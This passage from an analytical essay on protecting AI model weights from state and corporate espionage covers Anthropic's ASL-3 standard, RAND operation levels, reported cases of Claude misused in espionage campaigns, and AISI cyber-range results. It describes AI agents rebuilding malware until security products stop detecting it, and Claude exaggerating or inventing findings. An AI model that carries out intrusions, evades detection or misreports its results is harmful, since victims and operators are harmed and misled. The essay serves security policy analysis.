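Cloud computing also makes the scope uncertain. Anthropic offers its main models through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the machines that run a model need its weights. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's systems. It did not make clear how to classify a cloud company's employee who used authorised access to copy the weights for that company. The employee could count as part of a corporate espionage team, which ASL-3 covers, or as an insider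 with persistent access, which it excludes.

The answer affects whether the standard is achievable. If ASL-3 covers such employees, Anthropic's weights are only as secure as the weakest provider that holds them. If it doesn't, the promise to resist corporate espionage excludes some of the companies best placed to carry it out. A state could also recruit the same employee, in which case Anthropic's exclusions would clearly apply.

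Anthropic has since made the standard less specific. In the February report it wrote that its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid, and it now defines ASL-3 by general goals. It also describes ten notable controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, two-person approval, and a requirement to log in again every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. These would slow down many kinds of attacker. But a control's existence doesn't show how well it works, and according to the blog, Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten in the August report and didn't identify which six.

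Developers have good reason to withhold a list of weaknesses, since it would help attackers exploit them. An independent reviewer with access to the full text could resolve the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny. Version 3 requires such a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so at least for the next one.

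### Other developers and the law

Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in September 2023. It also cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples of governments starting to require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

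Requiring developers to publish a framework makes their promises easier to compare, but doesn't by itself determine which attackers they have to stop. Anthropic published a detailed framework in 2025 that excluded targeted state attacks, and another in 2026 that recommends protection against top-tier states without promising it. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough.

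A regulator with that power could ask a developer which state operations its security should stop, and how attractive it expects those states to find its next model. The developer knows more about the model, but the government's intelligence services may know more about the states. Without their help, the developer can describe its defences in detail but has to guess how much priority attackers will give to the model.

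## Does automated hacking blur the line between routine and top-priority operations?

RAND's benchmark for a top-priority (OC5) operation is 1,000 people working for years, but a smaller team with better tools can also qualify. AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps on their own) count as better tools, so the benchmark still applies when software does part of the work.

However, the operation may no longer be evidence that the state ranks the target highly. If AI agents do 80–90 per cent of the work, 100 to 200 people could do what once took 1,000. That staffing is close to RAND's benchmark of 100 people for a routine (OC4) operation, and the state would have to divert far fewer specialists from other targets. But if hacking is only half of the work, and the rest is recruiting spies and tampering with equipment, automating 80–90 per cent of the hacking still leaves work for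 550 to 600 people.

### How much work AI has done in real attacks

The 80–90 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

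Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings, so people had to check them. The estimate covers only what Anthropic could see on its service, and other teams seem to have taken over some of the access afterwards.

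In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company went further. It wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, the group that stole Microsoft's email. When security products recognised its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until they no longer did.
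- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- A lone French-speaking political hacker pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14.
- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

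Anthropic concluded that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Its cases support a narrower claim, that some small groups and individuals have done what used to take a skilled team. That might move an operation from OC2 to OC3 or perhaps OC4. None of the cases depended on an entirely new technique, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable.

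These cases are weak evidence about top-priority operations. A state would probably not run such an operation on the service of an American company that monitors for misuse and reports it to the authorities. The criminal who wanted the Claude model had cheap labour and a strong interest in the target, but still failed. A state could have added human agents and a stock of tested zero-days.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used AI to develop tools, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain some of the increase. The attackers'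 technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, which fits Anthropic's view that AI makes up for missing skill.

### Results from simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results, which include a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

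AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The newest results are from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Simulation | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
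| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the rise from three to six. The December result is stronger evidence of progress, because Zero Energy has better security than The Last Ones and AISI did not plant a way in. Zero Energy is also cheap to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2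 Astra, but that may be the time of its fastest run.

No human defenders took part in any of these tests. In The Last Ones, the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its computers. Help Net Security reported that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, and that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

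Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The absence of defenders matters most for judging top-priority operations, which may have to stay hidden for years. However, The Jakarta Post quoted AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

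A state won't have to rely on an American company's service for long to use this kind of AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. A state can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no developer can monitor how it is used.

### From 20 hours to 100 person-years

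A model that finishes The Last Ones has done about 20 hours of one expert's work, or two and a half days. A routine operation may take up to 100 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, or 10,000 times as long as the exercise.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would take just over five years to grow 10,000-fold from 20 hours. This extrapolation goes too far to use as a forecast, since the longest task behind the estimate takes 12 hours and newer models had already improved faster than the trend.

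AI may not have to handle a single task of 200,000 hours, because a hundred people would divide an operation of that size into many smaller tasks. If each $168 run replaced 20 hours of expert work, 10,000 runs would cover the 200,000 hours and cost $1.68 million, less than a fifth of RAND's budget ceiling for a routine operation. Parts that don't divide neatly, such as staying unnoticed in a network for a year, would be harder to automate.

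### What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

AI already makes it easier to find flaws, but it isn't clear by how much. If only one in ten of the Chinese-speaking group's possible zero-days were real, the group would still find about 14 real ones a year at that pace, more than the ten a year needed to maintain the stock of 69 in the earlier example. But if other people use similar AI to find and fix the same flaws, each one will stay usable for less time.

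Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems but solved only 19 of the company's 197 FrontierCyber challenges. The newer models would probably do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol is also the model that failed Zero Energy.

The last column of this table is mostly inference, because the published cases are about hacking rather than spying in person.

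| Part of an operation | What AI has made cheaper | What probably stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Continuous automated searches | Flaws in the best-protected systems |
| Writing tools | Rebuilding malware after defenders detect it | Tools that depend on secret knowledge of hardware |
| Sorting stolen data | Reading large amounts of it and picking out what looks valuable | People who can check the findings and know what the state needs |
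| Human agents | Research on possible recruits | Employees who will take the risk, and the time to win their trust |
| Physical access | Little | Someone who can get into the building |
| Supplier access | Reaching many customers through one online software provider | Access to hardware before delivery |
| Tolerance for exposure | Looking like an ordinary criminal | Leaders willing to accept the consequences if investigators find out |

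Gaining access through a supplier can be either a routine or a top-priority operation. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and used it to take the data of about 200 customers. This kind of access no longer requires a state's resources, but a state that wants to alter a chip still has to get to it at the factory or during delivery.

Exposure may also do less harm to a state. If a lone hacker can run a campaign that looks like a state's, investigators will find it harder to prove that a state was responsible. A state can also replace exposed malware more easily. But AI agents can attract attention, and Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the attack went on for so long.

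In RAND's 2024 scores, the six attack methods that gain most from top priority all involve people, premises or isolated equipment. These are mostly the methods that AI helps least. A state can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, but doing so doesn't get its candidate hired at a laboratory or get a person past the guards.

However, the scores may understate the effect of automation, because RAND assumed a victim with ordinary defences. Strong network security might once have protected a laboratory from all but the best-staffed operations. If AI agents can supply much of a large team's expertise, a routine operation might now succeed against such a laboratory too.

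### Does a target's rank still matter?

The effort model from earlier can show both possibilities. Suppose a developer's defence has a strength of 25, and AI cuts a state's cost per unit of effort by 90 per cent. In the last column, the developer also uses AI to make its defence ten times as strong.

| Value to the state | Chance of success before AI | With cheaper attacks | With cheaper attacks and stronger defence |
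|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 30 | 9% | 71% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% | 50% |

If attacks get cheaper and nothing else changes, the low-value target loses the most protection. It was previously not worth attacking, and now the state succeeds half the time. The gap between the most and least valuable targets shrinks from 50 percentage points to 34, so owners can infer less about a target's risk from its rank. Anthropic similarly argues that lower costs make "previously marginal targets viable".

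AI agents could operate implants like those the NSA left idle in 2011 because it had too few staff. The pump manufacturer might then face months of hacking instead of a round of deceptive emails.

Reported attack numbers are consistent with this. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising the use of AI, and the total doesn't separate attacks by states from attacks by criminals.

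The last column of the effort table shows the opposite case, where defenders gain as much as attackers and the old ranking matters as much as before. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several. An AI developer may have an extra advantage because it can use its newest model for defence before outsiders can use it to attack.

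Defenders would still find it difficult to match a 90 per cent fall in attackers' costs. Finding a flaw quickly helps only if someone also fixes it quickly, and Haigh urged organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

If AI makes networks much harder to break into, states will depend more on human agents, physical break-ins and altered hardware, which they will have to save for the targets they rank highest. If networks don't become much harder to break into, states can attack many more companies remotely, but will still have too few human agents to send one to each. A developer's rank as a target should therefore matter less when it plans its network security than when it decides how thoroughly to vet staff, guard buildings and check hardware.

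### What evidence would decide

Simulations with active defenders would be the most direct test of whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. AISI could run the same attacking model against a human security team with and without AI, and count an attack as failed if the defenders noticed it in time to respond. If attackers mostly succeeded even against a team with AI, the argument that AI makes it cheap to attack low-ranked targets would be much stronger. Records of how quickly real organisations find and fix flaws would help show whether the same thing was happening in practice.

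Real operations could show whether states have become less selective. If a state used AI to pursue half of the victims of an attack like the one on SolarWinds, instead of the 0.6 per cent that the SVR pursued, a target's priority would clearly matter less than it did in 2020. Investigators would have to check that the state did more than copy whatever it could reach, since AI also makes bulk theft easy.

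Court cases and leaked files could show where states send their human agents. If agents were still found mainly at a few leading laboratories while remote attacks spread to hundreds of companies, both conclusions would be partly right. If states began stealing highly valued models by remote hacking alone, even from laboratories with strong network security, the distinction between routine and top-priority operations would be much less useful for deciding how to protect model weights.
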